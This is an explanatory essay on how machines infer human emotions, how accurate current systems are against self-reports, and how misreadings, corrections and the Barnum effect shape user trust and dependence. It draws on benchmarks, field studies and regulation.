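# How errors in machine emotion inference affect user trust and dependence

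## How machines infer feelings and what it means to trust them

Emotion inference is a machine's estimate of what a person feels, based on their words, voice, face, body or physiological signals such as heart rate. Chatbots do it when they fit a reply to a user's mood, and so does software that scores call-centre staff on how pleasant they sound. Each estimate is called a reading, and a misreading is one that does not match what the person reports feeling.

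Suppose a nurse gets home from a night shift and types to a chatbot, "fine. whatever. just give me something to cook." The chatbot says she sounds angry and asks whether something happened at work. She replies that she isn't angry and has been up for twenty hours. The chatbot apologises for mistaking tiredness for anger and suggests a ten-minute pasta dish. The next evening, after a row with her sister, she asks the same chatbot what she is feeling.

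That episode has seven steps. Her message is the signal, from which the system forms a reading (anger). That reading shapes its response (the question about work). She notices that something is wrong, which requires an expectation violation, a gap between the reading she expected and the one she got. The system then corrects itself, her trust in it changes, and the change shows in her later use. The sequence can also stop early. If she had half believed that she was angry, she would not have questioned the reading, and there would have been no correction to judge.

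The last step is puzzling because the nurse returns with a harder question, even though her only evidence of the chatbot's skill at reading her is one failure. Perhaps the correction raised her perceived understanding, which is her rating of how well the system understood her situation. That rating can rise without any change in the system's accuracy.

### From a signal to a reading

Most chatbots have only text from which to infer feelings. Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues point out in *Empathic Prompting* (2025) that text leaves out tone of voice and facial movement, and that irony, sarcasm and politeness cause errors in simple methods of scoring text for emotion. A microphone adds the tone and speed of speech, and a camera adds facial movement. In *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues list the electrical activity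 of the brain, heart and skin among physiological signals.

Each bodily signal gives only partial information about what a person feels, even though such signals seem more objective than words. Picard (2010), in *Affective Computing*, describes a young autistic woman whose wristband recorded her skin conductance during an evening when she gave a talk. Her skin conductance fell while she paced beforehand and peaked while she spoke. This measure tracks how activated the body is, so the peak shows that she was keyed up but not whether she was enjoying herself.

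Most systems infer feelings by imitating human judgments. People attach emotion labels to thousands of faces, recordings or sentences, and the software learns which features go with which labels. It therefore learns mostly observed emotion, which onlookers judge from outside, rather than felt emotion, which only the person can report. Physiological systems are a partial exception because their training data often include participants' own reports. Older systems accepted one fixed type of input and returned one fixed type of output. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, are more flexible. Wu and colleagues describe such a model as taking the evidence together with an instruction in plain words and writing its answer as a label, a set of scores or an explanation.

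Labels are the simpler output. The psychologist Paul Ekman's list, in its usual version, has six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Tiredness isn't on it, so a system restricted to those six cannot label the nurse correctly, and anger or sadness may be the closest option. A longer list doesn't necessarily help. The eight-label alternative that Wu and colleagues describe splits positive feeling into amusement, awe, contentment and excitement, but it also has no label for tiredness.

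Scores put a feeling at a point on continuous scales, usually three of them:

- Valence is how pleasant the feeling is.
- Arousal is how activated the person is, from sleepy or calm at one end to highly energetic at the other.
- Dominance is how much in control the person feels. Definitions differ on whether this means control over the feeling itself or a more general sense of being in charge.

*Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026), for instance, places contentment at 0.75, 0.22 and 0.564 on the three scales and sadness at −0.896, −0.424 and −0.672. Numbers like these also depend on human judgment. For one dictionary of 20,000 words, crowd workers looked at four words at a time and picked the ones that fitted a scale best and worst. The compilers then converted these choices into scores.

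The chatbot may have judged the nurse's valence about right but her arousal badly wrong. Exhaustion and anger can be equally unpleasant, but they differ in arousal. The training material for volunteers in *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment* (2025) describes anger as low in valence, high in arousal and moderate to high in dominance, and it places calm or sleepy states at the bottom of the arousal scale. Arousal is easy to misjudge from text because curt lower-case typing is decent evidence that someone is having a bad time but reveals little about how much energy she has left.

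### Readings that never appear on the screen

The nurse saw no label or scores, so she had to work out the machine's reading from the wording of its reply. This was easy only because the reply happened to name anger.

Stacchio and colleagues built a chatbot whose hidden processing of emotion can be inspected. A camera films the user's face during the chat, and commercial software turns the video into an emotion label with scores for intensity, valence and arousal. The server summarizes the last three seconds of these results and adds the summary to the user's words in the prompt, the text that the language model receives. For example, an outburst about a terrible day at work reaches the model labeled as anger, with intensity 0.75, valence −0.7 and arousal 0.8. The model has standing instructions to use shorter sentences and a faster pace when arousal is above 0.6, and a calm, reassuring tone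 when valence is below −0.6.

The user sees the model's reply but not the emotion reading behind it. Some readings do show up in the reply, because the model is instructed to gently mention any mismatch between the user's face and words, then ask a question. But if the software mistakes a user's yawn for a snarl and the model only responds with brisker sentences, she sees almost nothing she could object to.

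An ordinary text chatbot has no camera and no tag, so there is no record of how it reads a user's emotions. It still seems to form something like a reading. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, used the internal activity of a small language model to identify which of ten emotions a description expressed, and did so well above chance and somewhat better than from word frequencies alone. According to *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), the user's initial emotion stays detectable in such activity for hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) into the reply. Neither finding establishes that the model uses this information to choose its words. The reply also gives the user a poor guide to what emotion the model detected. In the model that Bollepally and colleagues studied, answers to furious messages rarely registered internally as fury, which is probably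 desirable, since few people want their fury returned.

### From an unpublished note to a legal duty

The idea that computers should infer feelings dates from the 1990s. Rosalind Picard, then a young engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, circulated a technical note called "Affective Computing", which she defined as computing that "relates to, arises from, and deliberately influences emotion". A journal rejected it, and one reviewer thought it was better suited to an in-flight magazine. She renamed her research group after the idea anyway, in August 1995.

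By about 2021, companies and authorities were using or testing the technology on job candidates, drivers, school classes and travellers at borders, according to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*. In NYU Steinhardt's *Alexa, Am I Happy?*, the media scholar Edward Kang describes call centres where operators can earn bonuses if the software rates their voices as pleasant enough, and proposals to use the same methods for loans, mental health screening and dating apps. The Irish Times article *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports that patent records show Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are interested in data on how people feel at work. A patent does not mean that a company has built a product or is close to doing so.

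Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the European Union prohibits emotion inference in the workplace, with two exceptions. However, the EU AI Act's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* defines such systems as those that infer emotions from biometric data, so a chatbot that works from typed words seems to fall outside the definition. The recital also counts anger as an emotion but fatigue as a physical state, so the law would treat the nurse's two possible feelings differently.

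China has made some emotion inference compulsory. In April 2026, five government bodies published measures on human-like AI services, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules require companion platforms, which offer "sustained emotional interaction", to detect emotional distress and intervene in a crisis (Xinhua, 2026). According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary (2026), an earlier draft required providers to assess how dependent each user had become on the product. Providers would have to infer dependence as well, which is hardly easier than inferring distress.

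### Trust, reliance and dependence

"She trusts the chatbot" can mean that she believes what it tells her, that she acts on it, or that she can no longer manage without it. In practice, one can occur without the others. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which draws on autopilots, ships and industrial plants, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

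A driver trusts her satnav if she believes its route will get her there, and relies on it if she follows its instruction to turn left. She may rely on it with very little trust because she is in heavy traffic and has no time to look at a map. Lee and See list time, effort, workload and self-confidence among the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance. Researchers therefore can't reliably infer what people will do from a trust questionnaire, or what they believe from a log of their actions.

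Dependence is reliance that has become hard to give up, or that has displaced the person's own judgment or other people. Our driver depends on the satnav if she can't find her sister's house without it after six years of visits. Similarly, a nurse would depend on a chatbot that reads feelings if she no longer decided whether she was angry without asking it first.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. A driver with calibrated trust follows the satnav on motorways but doubts it on a housing estate finished last month. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Overtrust can lead to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust can lead to disuse,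 as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Users also have to calibrate their trust separately for each function. A year of fixing the nurse's spreadsheets without an error would give her almost no evidence of how well the chatbot reads her moods. A satnav also gives feedback that an emotion reading doesn't, because the driver finds out whether the directions led to the right place.

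Lee and See trace trust to information about a system's performance (how well it has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its makers built it). This helps explain why a correction might raise trust. The chatbot's apology confirms an error, which counts against its performance. But the apology is mildly encouraging about process, because it shows that the system can revise its readings, and it looks like evidence that the system was built to help the nurse. In research on relationships between people, which Lee and See apply to machines, trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. So the nurse could trust the chatbot more after a failure without being foolish, though whether she should depends on what she can infer from the correction about the next reading.

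Chatbots strain this framework. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) call the research on trust in automation foundational, but object that it developed around bounded tasks with outputs that are fairly easy to measure. A chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so by interaction 500 her own behaviour has helped make it a different system from the one she used at interaction 10. Many chatbots also invite responses other than trust, such as attachment. The objection seems right within limits. It makes calibration harder to achieve and measure, but the idea still applies because the reading on any given evening can be compared with what the nurse says she felt.

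### Who finds the mistake

The chatbot made its correction visible by telling the nurse that its earlier reading was wrong and giving her a new one. If it had just dropped the subject of anger and sent the recipe, she would not have known whether it had revised its reading or only changed the topic.

The correction was also prompted, since it came after she objected. The system makes an unprompted correction on its own, before the user objects. Suppose she had ignored the question about work and asked only whether the pasta would keep until her next night shift. If the chatbot had then written that it had taken her for angry and now thought she was probably exhausted, that correction would have been unprompted, because she had mentioned the night shift but hadn't objected.

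In the prompted case, the nurse told the chatbot both that its reading was wrong and what the right answer was. The chatbot's apology showed only that it gives way when a user contradicts it. A system that gives way to everyone would have apologized in the same way if she had been furious and in denial about it. To correct itself unprompted, a system has to check its earlier reading against new evidence and conclude that the reading was wrong. This is some sign that it can catch its own errors, but a single correction is weak evidence, since a system can also abandon a reading that was right. A user who had missed the mistake learns of it only from the correction, so her trust may drop just when she has slightly more reason to trust the system.

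## How accurate emotion inference is and where it fails

Measuring a system's errors requires a standard for the correct answer. Researchers have used three: the emotion a person reports, the emotion an observer perceives, and the emotion an actor portrays. For example, a nurse might say she was exhausted when she wrote a message. A stranger who saw only the message might well say she was angry, and an actor playing an angry person might type the same words. The same system can score well against one standard and poorly against another.

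### Whose answer counts

Acted expressions come with the clearest labels because the script specifies the emotion. Edward Kang explains in an interview published by NYU Steinhardt that developers have traditionally hired actors to smile for happiness or shout for anger, then treated the performance as the emotion itself. He thinks this produces caricatures. Even actors don't reliably produce these caricatures when they have a full situation to work with. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of professionals responding to detailed scenarios and found that only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately consistent and distinctive facial expressions.

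Most datasets of written text are labelled by onlookers rather than by the writers themselves. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. In the study, 123 American social media users submitted 729 of their own posts and labelled the emotions each one expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. The researchers compared these labels with the writers' own using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a labeller misses emotions or adds ones the writer didn't mark. People of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, people who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28, and the models scored 0.40. One writer marked a post introducing a pet dove called Toki as love, excitement and optimism, but the words gave a stranger very little evidence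 of those emotions.

The models beat the human onlookers but were still wrong much of the time, which is roughly what one should expect from a system that learns from onlookers' labels. Suppose nine out of ten onlookers would call the nurse's message angry. A system that also calls it angry matches nine labels in ten but is still wrong about what the nurse felt. Training it on more such labels would only make it repeat the mistake more consistently. Agreement among labellers doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since the five models generally agreed with one another more than the human labellers did and still made these errors. An experiment with a delivery robot, described in a later section, also found lower agreement with self-reports than with onlookers' labels.

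### Can people be wrong about their own feelings?

Self-reports can be wrong because people misjudge their emotions, tick boxes carelessly, lack the right word, or deny being angry when their behavior suggests otherwise. Li and colleagues found that some writers' labels for their own posts looked spurious, and that writers had marked many emotional-sounding posts as neutral. Nobody else could check which of these labels were true. Self-reports are also open to suggestion. As the next section describes, some people accept even random feedback about their moods, so a report that someone gives after hearing the machine's reading is poor evidence that the reading was right.

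Self-report has these limits, but they don't make the other measures any better. If the nurse is an imperfect judge of her own anger, a stranger who sees one line of her typing is in a worse position to judge it. A bodily signal such as skin conductance can't prove her wrong either, since it shows only activation. Researchers can keep the machine's reading from influencing her report by collecting the report first.

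Researchers can also estimate how much careless reporting lowers a system's measured accuracy. Random noise in self-reports limits the correlation that any system can reach, and the limit depends on how consistent the reports are. If two reports of the same feeling by the same person would correlate at 0.8, even a system that read feelings perfectly would correlate with a single report at only √0.8, or about 0.89. Noise therefore makes every system look a little worse than it is, but it can't explain a very low score unless people are answering almost at random.

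No current method can score an emotion inference when the person is sincerely wrong about what she feels. But self-report has another advantage for studying trust, because users compare a chatbot's reading with what they believe they feel. That belief determines whether they notice an error, even when the belief is mistaken.

### What a scowl is worth

For decades, much of the industry assumed that emotions could be read from faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) quotes a Microsoft website's claim that emotions such as anger and disgust are "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". The five researchers, from psychology, neuroscience and computer science, tested this assumption against more than 1,000 published findings.

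The accuracy of software that labels scowling people angry depends on how often people who scowl are angry. Most people's intuition is about the reverse, how often angry people scowl, and the two can differ a great deal. In the Association for Psychological Science release *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says angry people scowl about 25% of the time on average. As an example with otherwise invented numbers, suppose a woman is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments in a week and scowls in 25 of those angry moments. If she also scowls in 5% of the other 900, because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes, that adds 45 scowls. Only 25 of her 70 scowls, or 36%, then come from anger.

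Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for treating a facial movement as a sign of an emotion. It must occur reliably when people feel the emotion and rarely when they don't, the pattern must hold across studies and populations, and there must be independent evidence that the person is in that state. By the thresholds they adopt, support is strong if people make the movement 70% to 90% of the time when they feel the emotion, and weak if they make it 20% to 39% of the time. Scowling in anger falls in the weak range. They accept that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but argue that this isn't nearly often enough to justify how courts, security agencies and software companies use it. Kang reports that Microsoft has since committed to removing emotion recognition from its facial recognition products.

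*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) draws on 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan, and describes 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Faces evidently carry information about feelings, but a pattern found across tens of thousands of videos can still be a weak guide to what one person feels at a particular moment.

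Facial expressions may be an especially poor guide to emotion when people talk to a machine. Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, had 20 people aged 22 to 90 talk to a small humanoid robot about family, nature or animals. One program read their faces while a language model analysed their words every three turns. The participants kept serious, concentrated faces even when they reported positive feelings, which the researchers call a "poker face" effect, and the analysis of their words matched their reports much better. The sample is small, and the conversations were unusual because the robot was often trying to provoke disgust or surprise. The finding is still plausible, since people smile partly for the benefit of others and may not bother to smile at a robot.

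### How well current models do

Newer models that combine video, sound and text still often misidentify emotions. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on about 6,500 short video clips, each with a list of possible labels. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39.3% on recognition, and the average was 29.4%. The correct answers came from existing public datasets, so the scores measure agreement with earlier labels rather than with new reports from the people in the clips.

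Zhang and colleagues also scored the reasoning each model gave for its answer. GPT-4o had the highest reasoning score, 79.8%, but its recognition score was only 27.8%, so most steps in its explanations were judged sound while most of its conclusions were wrong. GPT-4o also did the scoring, which may have been biased toward its own style, although five human experts who rescored a sample agreed closely with its scores. If the result holds, a convincing explanation is poor evidence that an emotion reading is right, which is a problem for users who rely on explanations to decide what to believe.

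The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, and progress since then is hard to measure. *MER-R1* (2026) used the same benchmark but with a different model as judge, because the original was no longer available, so scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

Two benchmarks from May 2026 use self-report as the yardstick, which makes them more relevant here. Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events, about 95 words each, along with the writers' own emotion labels. Five strangers then labelled each of 500 accounts, and six language models did the whole set. For negative emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64 on F1 against the strangers' 0.56. For positive emotions the order reversed, with the strangers at 0.62 and the best model, GPT-5.2, at 0.56. The models kept missing hope, gratitude and inspiration.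 (The positive gap depends on the method of averaging. When the researchers pooled all the labels, Claude drew about level with the strangers.)

Sun and colleagues gave models extra text about how the writer had judged the event, such as who was responsible and how much control she had. The models estimated those judgments better when the writer had supplied the text, but their results mostly got worse when they generated it themselves, with GPT-5.2's score on negative emotions falling by 0.10. The models tended to describe the events in exaggerated emotional language, which may have skewed their results. The study didn't test self-correction, but it suggests that a system that reconsiders its reading of a user's emotions without new information from the user could easily make that reading less accurate.

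*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven models could predict the emotions people reported while talking to chatbots. Eleven American participants held 200 conversations and tagged their own emotions along the way, choosing from 20 mood words. On exact matches, ten of the models had F1 scores between 0.13 and 0.14, and the other scored 0.11. Partial credit for near misses, such as "nervous" for "jittery", raised the scores only to between 0.23 and 0.28.

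The chat benchmark is a harder task, so its lower scores don't show that models got worse. A 95-word account of an upsetting event contains far more evidence than one turn in a chat about hobbies, and participants tagged their moods only when they chose to. No single accuracy figure for emotion inference can cover both tasks. The nurse's nine-word message is much closer to the harder task.

The models differed far more in how well they could predict which reply a participant would prefer. Claude Opus 4.7 picked the preferred one of two replies 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while five of the eleven models produced rankings that correlated slightly negatively with the participants' own. A model's rank on this task was largely independent of its rank on emotion labels. A model can therefore be good at writing what people like to hear without being particularly good at telling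 how they feel. A model can also recognize how people feel but respond poorly. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

Lubrano and colleagues also asked each model to identify what had felt off in conversations that participants had rated poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never got it right, and Opus 4.7 almost never did. Other models, including the older Opus 4.6, did better, and scores at or near zero may reflect a quirk in how the two models answered. But a system that can't tell why a conversation went wrong can't be expected to correct itself unprompted.

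### Who gets misread more often

Average scores hide differences between users. In Lubrano and colleagues' data, the partial-credit score was 0.31 for participants without a mental health diagnosis and 0.20 for those with one, and all eleven models showed the gap. The groups contained only six and five people, so a couple of unusual participants could strongly affect the scores. Lubrano and colleagues also suspect that the 20 mood words suit people with anxiety, depression, autism or ADHD less well, which would explain part of the gap. Kang similarly worries that autistic people may express emotion in ways that speech systems were never built to understand.

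Models did worst in the 40 conversations where the participant's mood declined, scoring 0.20, compared with 0.29 where it improved. People whose mood is declining also have the most to lose from being misread.

Shared background seems to help human labellers. For each post, Li and colleagues compared the majority verdict of three people who matched the author in age group, gender and race with that of three people who didn't. The median score was 0.29 for the first group and zero for the second, so on at least half the posts the outsiders' majority verdict contained none of the author's emotions. Individual labellers differed much less, scoring 0.30 if they matched the author and 0.28 if they didn't. The outsiders probably each noticed different emotions, most of which the vote then discarded. This matters for machines because many datasets settle their labels by majority vote. Telling the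 language models the author's age, gender and race made a detectable difference, but it was too small to be useful.

Evidence across cultures is thinner and mostly concerns faces. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) reports two studies among the Hadza of northern Tanzania that found little sign of a universal ability to read emotions from faces. The findings fit the idea that people learn from their culture what facial movements mean. The evidence on text has a large gap. The participants in CAREBench came from the United States and Britain, and the writers in Li's study and the participants in AttuneBench were all in the United States. None of these studies measured how well the same models would read a user in Lagos or Jakarta.

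### Two weeks of everyday readings

Benchmarks test emotion readings after the fact, whereas *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, October 2026) tested them as people went about their lives. PAIR is a conversational agent with an animated avatar. Of the 24 American adults recruited, 19 completed the 14-day study. They were aged 18 to 33 and mostly familiar with AI, and none was receiving psychological treatment.

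In each session, participants typed or spoke a few sentences about something that had happened. The system, which used Claude Opus 4.8, estimated their valence, arousal and dominance while they rated the same three things on nine-point scales. It then talked with them for about ten turns, asking about the situation, acknowledging their feelings and suggesting something to do, such as breathing before an exam or starting with the easiest part of a task. Afterwards, participants rated themselves again and the system made a second estimate. The system never showed participants its estimates, so the estimates couldn't influence their ratings. Participants completed 1,093 sessions, an average of 57.5 each, and half of the sessions took less than three minutes.

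The table gives the accuracy of the first estimate. The last two columns divide each scale into low (1 to 5) and high (6 to 9) and give the share of sessions in which the system's estimate fell in the correct group.

| Scale | Correlation with self-report | Mean error in points | Low or high correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.68 | 1.20 | 78% | 52% |
| Dominance | 0.54 | 1.30 | 72% | 50% |
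| Arousal | 0.24 | 1.65 | 62% | 55% |

The nurse's case fits this pattern. The system could usually tell whether someone felt good or bad, but it was poor at judging how activated they were. Its arousal estimates correlated with self-reports at only 0.24. Noise in the self-reports can't be the main reason, because noise alone would lower a perfect reader's correlation that far only if two reports of the same feeling correlated at about 0.06. A likelier reason is that the system worked only from text, so when participants spoke, their tone of voice was lost in transcription. One participant complained that it took her emotions "way too extreme", and another distinguished venting from actually being angry. After the conversations, the system also estimated people's arousal 1.1 points too low on average. Its estimates suggested that it had calmed them, but they rated themselves slightly more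 activated than before.

Quan and colleagues later reran all the descriptions through two simpler methods of estimating valence. One looked up each word in a scored dictionary and averaged the results. Its mean error was 1.68 points and its correlation with self-report was 0.32. The other used the same language model without the "scaffold", the step-by-step prompt that has the model work out how the person judged the event before it estimates the feeling. Its mean error was 1.33 and its correlation was 0.64. The full system, with the scaffold, reached 1.20 and 0.68. So about 70% of the reduction in error relative to the dictionary came from using a language model, and the scaffold added a modest improvement.

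If the nurse rates her evening at 4, slightly on the unpleasant side, an error of average size, 1.2 points, would put the system's estimate near 3 or near 5. The error would be larger on some evenings, and even 1.2 points is large compared with the changes the system was meant to produce. Participants' valence rose by about half a point in an average session, and by 1.3 points in sessions that began with low valence. With errors of this size, the system's estimates would often not show whether a particular conversation had helped.

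The system misjudged whether valence was low or high in 22% of sessions, or almost one a day for a typical participant, though some of these errors were near misses, such as a 5 for a 6. The correlation of 0.68 may overstate how well the system tracks changes in any one person's mood. It pools sessions from all 19 people, so part of it could come just from the system learning that some participants were generally more cheerful than others.

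### Feeling understood without an accurate reading

Participants also rated how well the system had understood them in each session, and the average was 5.45 out of 7. These ratings were almost unrelated to the size of the numerical errors. If people felt less understood when the estimate was further off, the correlation between error and understanding would be clearly negative. Its 95% confidence interval was −0.17 to 0.15 for valence, −0.08 to 0.13 for arousal, and −0.05 to 0.26 for dominance. These intervals allow at most a weak negative correlation, and the dominance data lean slightly towards a positive one.

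The study doesn't show that people are indifferent to whether a machine reads them correctly, because participants never saw the system's numerical estimates. They judged the conversation, and a system can ask a sensible question even when its estimate is two points off. It can also recover from a poor first estimate. Fourteen of the 19 participants valued its clarifying questions, and one felt that it understood her situation well after three or four exchanges, by which time the first estimate hardly mattered. The nurse's reaction to the word "angry" suggests that a wrong reading matters more when it appears on the screen.

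The finding shows that users' ratings of how well the system understood them are a poor measure of its accuracy. A company that tracked only these ratings would have little chance of telling a month of good estimates from a month of bad ones. A user can't judge accuracy this way either. Her sense of being understood is real information about the conversation, but she can infer almost nothing from it about how close the hidden estimate was, so it is a poor basis for deciding how far to trust the next one.

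Users react to failures they can see. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) collected 695 conversations in which 109 office workers rated chatbots' empathy reply by reply. Conversations with even one poor reply tended to get a substantially lower overall rating. The ratings were also very personal. A language model that tried to predict them from the transcripts on a five-level scale was right 49% of the time, partly because people had expectations they never stated. Whether users feel understood seems to depend on whether the conversation meets those expectations, and accurately inferring their emotions is only one way to meet them.

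### Corrections, memory and attachment

In the PAIR study, the system invited participants to correct it when they rated its understanding at 4 or below. Mood valence fell by an average of 0.27 points in sessions with a correction and rose by 0.56 in sessions without one. The difference persisted among the 12 participants who had both kinds of session.

This doesn't mean that correcting the system made anyone feel worse. The invitation to correct it appeared only after a low rating, and whatever spoiled the conversation could also have spoiled the mood. To isolate the effect of correcting, researchers would have to invite corrections in a random half of sessions with equally low ratings. The study also doesn't show how people respond when a system announces that it has misread them, because the users made the corrections, and many concerned the system's memory, its understanding of the situation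 or the kind of help it offered rather than emotion.

It does show what tends to happen after users correct the system. Six participants noticed that the system had used their feedback, and one of them found its language calmer after she objected to its exaggerations. Nine described corrections that didn't last, or gave up correcting it. The design may explain some of this, because the system carried over a summary of at most 150 words from one day to the next, with room for only the two most recent corrections. Users would therefore have good reason to doubt such a system if it promised to remember a correction.

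Participants felt that the system was getting to know them. They rated its learning over time at 5.37 out of 7, and their ratings of its helpfulness rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. But the error in its valence estimates showed no reliable decline over the same period. The error trended slightly downward, so the system may have learned something, but much less than the ratings would suggest. Some of the adjustment came from the users. One participant learned to state emotions outright. Another softened her wording when the system overreacted, and said she couldn't separate its improvement from her own.

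Some also grew fond of it. Four called it a friend, nine liked having a listener that expected little or nothing in return, and three told it private things they would have hesitated to tell other people. "On day 15, I actually missed talking to it," one participant said. Quan and colleagues treat this as a warning sign and recommend that such systems support people's existing human relationships and help them end the relationship with the system deliberately. These reports aren't yet evidence of dependence. The study lasted two weeks, scheduled daily check-ins and paid people up to $80 for completing it, so nobody knows how many would have kept talking to the system without the schedule and the money.

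## Why people accept wrong readings of their feelings

An error can lower trust only if the user notices it. The nurse noticed at once because the chatbot named a feeling she knew she didn't have. Other people have watched a display unconnected to their feelings and judged it fairly accurate.

### A meter that moved at random

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to choose three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally and to write a paragraph about each. As they typed, a gauge on the page called the "E-meter" moved between negative and positive. Participants were told on the page that an algorithm was assessing their writing, but each word of more than four letters moved the needle at random, and these movements slowly added up to a positive or negative trend. Short words had no effect, so the meter appeared to skip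 uninformative ones such as "the". The researchers already had models that predicted mood from journal entries, but they first wanted to see how people would respond to the framing alone.

The median accuracy rating was 5 ("slightly accurate") on a scale of 1 to 7. Nearly twice as many people rated the meter accurate as inaccurate.

Many participants had also tested the meter. One typed "father" and then "trust", saw the needle rise both times, and inferred that the algorithm associated family and trust with good things. A needle moving at random would rise for both words about one time in four. Another participant added a couple of positive words to the end of a gloomy paragraph, saw the needle stay put, and found its lack of sensitivity "somewhat impressive". These two participants credited the meter for opposite results. Typing "father" ten times would have shown that the needle moved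 at random, but nobody seems to have tried that.

When the meter's reading was clearly wrong, people made excuses for it. "I did not give it enough to work with," one wrote. Another first called the reading somewhat inaccurate because one of the three events had been negative, then reasoned that the other two were very positive and settled on "rather accurate".

Three people wrote as if the meter could detect their real mood regardless of what they had written. One of them had had a hard week but wrote mostly about minor problems and some pleasant moments. This person scored the writing at 3, while the meter showed 1, and commented that "strictly from the writing" the needle should have been closer to neutral, but attributed the difference to the hard week. This excuse is more damaging than the others because it covers every possible error. Any mismatch between the needle and the words can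 be taken as a sign that the meter has detected a feeling the words don't express.

The numbers themselves are weak evidence. Four of the 12 were contacts of the researchers, who changed the system after each of those sessions, and the other eight were volunteers from Reddit. A split of seven to four, for example, would fit "nearly twice as many", and a split at least that favourable to the meter would come up by chance more than a quarter of the time if people were equally likely to go either way. A needle that drifts one way or the other will also suit some writers by luck. There was no working meter for comparison, so nobody can tell how much a real one would have gained by being right. And "slightly accurate" is a mild verdict from people who had nothing riding on it. The excuses are the more valuable result, since they show how a person can look straight at a misreading and not count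 it as one. (Whether an explanation of the system would have helped is a separate matter, which Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, took up in later work.)

### Profiles that people hesitated to correct

*Can an algorithm know the "real you"?* (Warshaw, Matthews and colleagues, 2015) examined KnowMe, a system that, unlike the E-meter, gave its users a way to object. KnowMe inferred people's personality and values from their social media posts and described them in a short paragraph. According to *You Are What You Post*, an article in the local newspaper Good Times, 18 volunteers from a San Francisco Bay Area business tried it, and all but one agreed that it had captured their personality. One volunteer was "a little shocked" that it worked so well from so few tweets.

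Users could edit their profiles, but Warshaw and colleagues found that users felt unqualified to change much because they trusted the "expert" algorithm. Springer and colleagues, one of whom was a KnowMe researcher, add that users hesitated to change even statements they disagreed with or found unflattering. "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am," one user said.

Users had some reason to defer to KnowMe. It scored each trait as a percentile of the population, and a person can know herself well without knowing whether she is more anxious than 60% or 80% of other people. The algorithm was also real, so it may have been right in some of the cases where users deferred. A reading of someone's current mood doesn't require the same comparison, because people can know they aren't angry without knowing how angry others are.

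The hesitation to object still matters for emotion inference, because a prompted correction depends on the user objecting. If people don't object to descriptions they think are wrong, a company that counts objections will undercount its errors. If the company then trains the system on users' edits, the system will also learn to treat silence as agreement.

### Statements that fit anyone

Another possible explanation for KnowMe's near-perfect approval rate is that its statements may be general enough to fit nearly anyone. The Good Times journalist ran the same algorithm on her old Facebook posts and got the statement "You can be perceived as compulsive." She thought this was unflattering but possible. Nearly anyone could think the same, since most people have seemed compulsive to somebody at some time.

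People accept vague, general descriptions as specifically true of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. In the classic demonstration, *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and a week later handed each of them a sketch supposedly based on their answers. All the sketches were identical, and he had taken most of the statements from an astrology book. One statement was that the student was sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. On average the students rated the sketch about 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy. Paul Meehl named the effect after the showman P. T. Barnum in *Wanted – A Good Cookbook* (1956), where he complained that clinical reports were full of such statements.

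Forer's design also shows that the KnowMe interviews couldn't settle how much of the approval came from accuracy. To find out, the researchers would have had to give some volunteers a stranger's profile and compare the ratings. The journalist had expected something like an astrology reading and came away impressed, but one would expect that reaction whether or not the algorithm worked.

*Cold Reading* (Hyman, 1977) explains how a fortune-teller uses interaction to persuade a stranger that she knows all about him. She opens with statements that fit most people, watches his reactions, and builds on whatever he responds to. She also tells him beforehand that the reading will succeed only if he cooperates, so he searches his memory for matches and takes the blame if he finds none. The E-meter user who hadn't given the meter "enough to work with" made the same excuse without being prompted.

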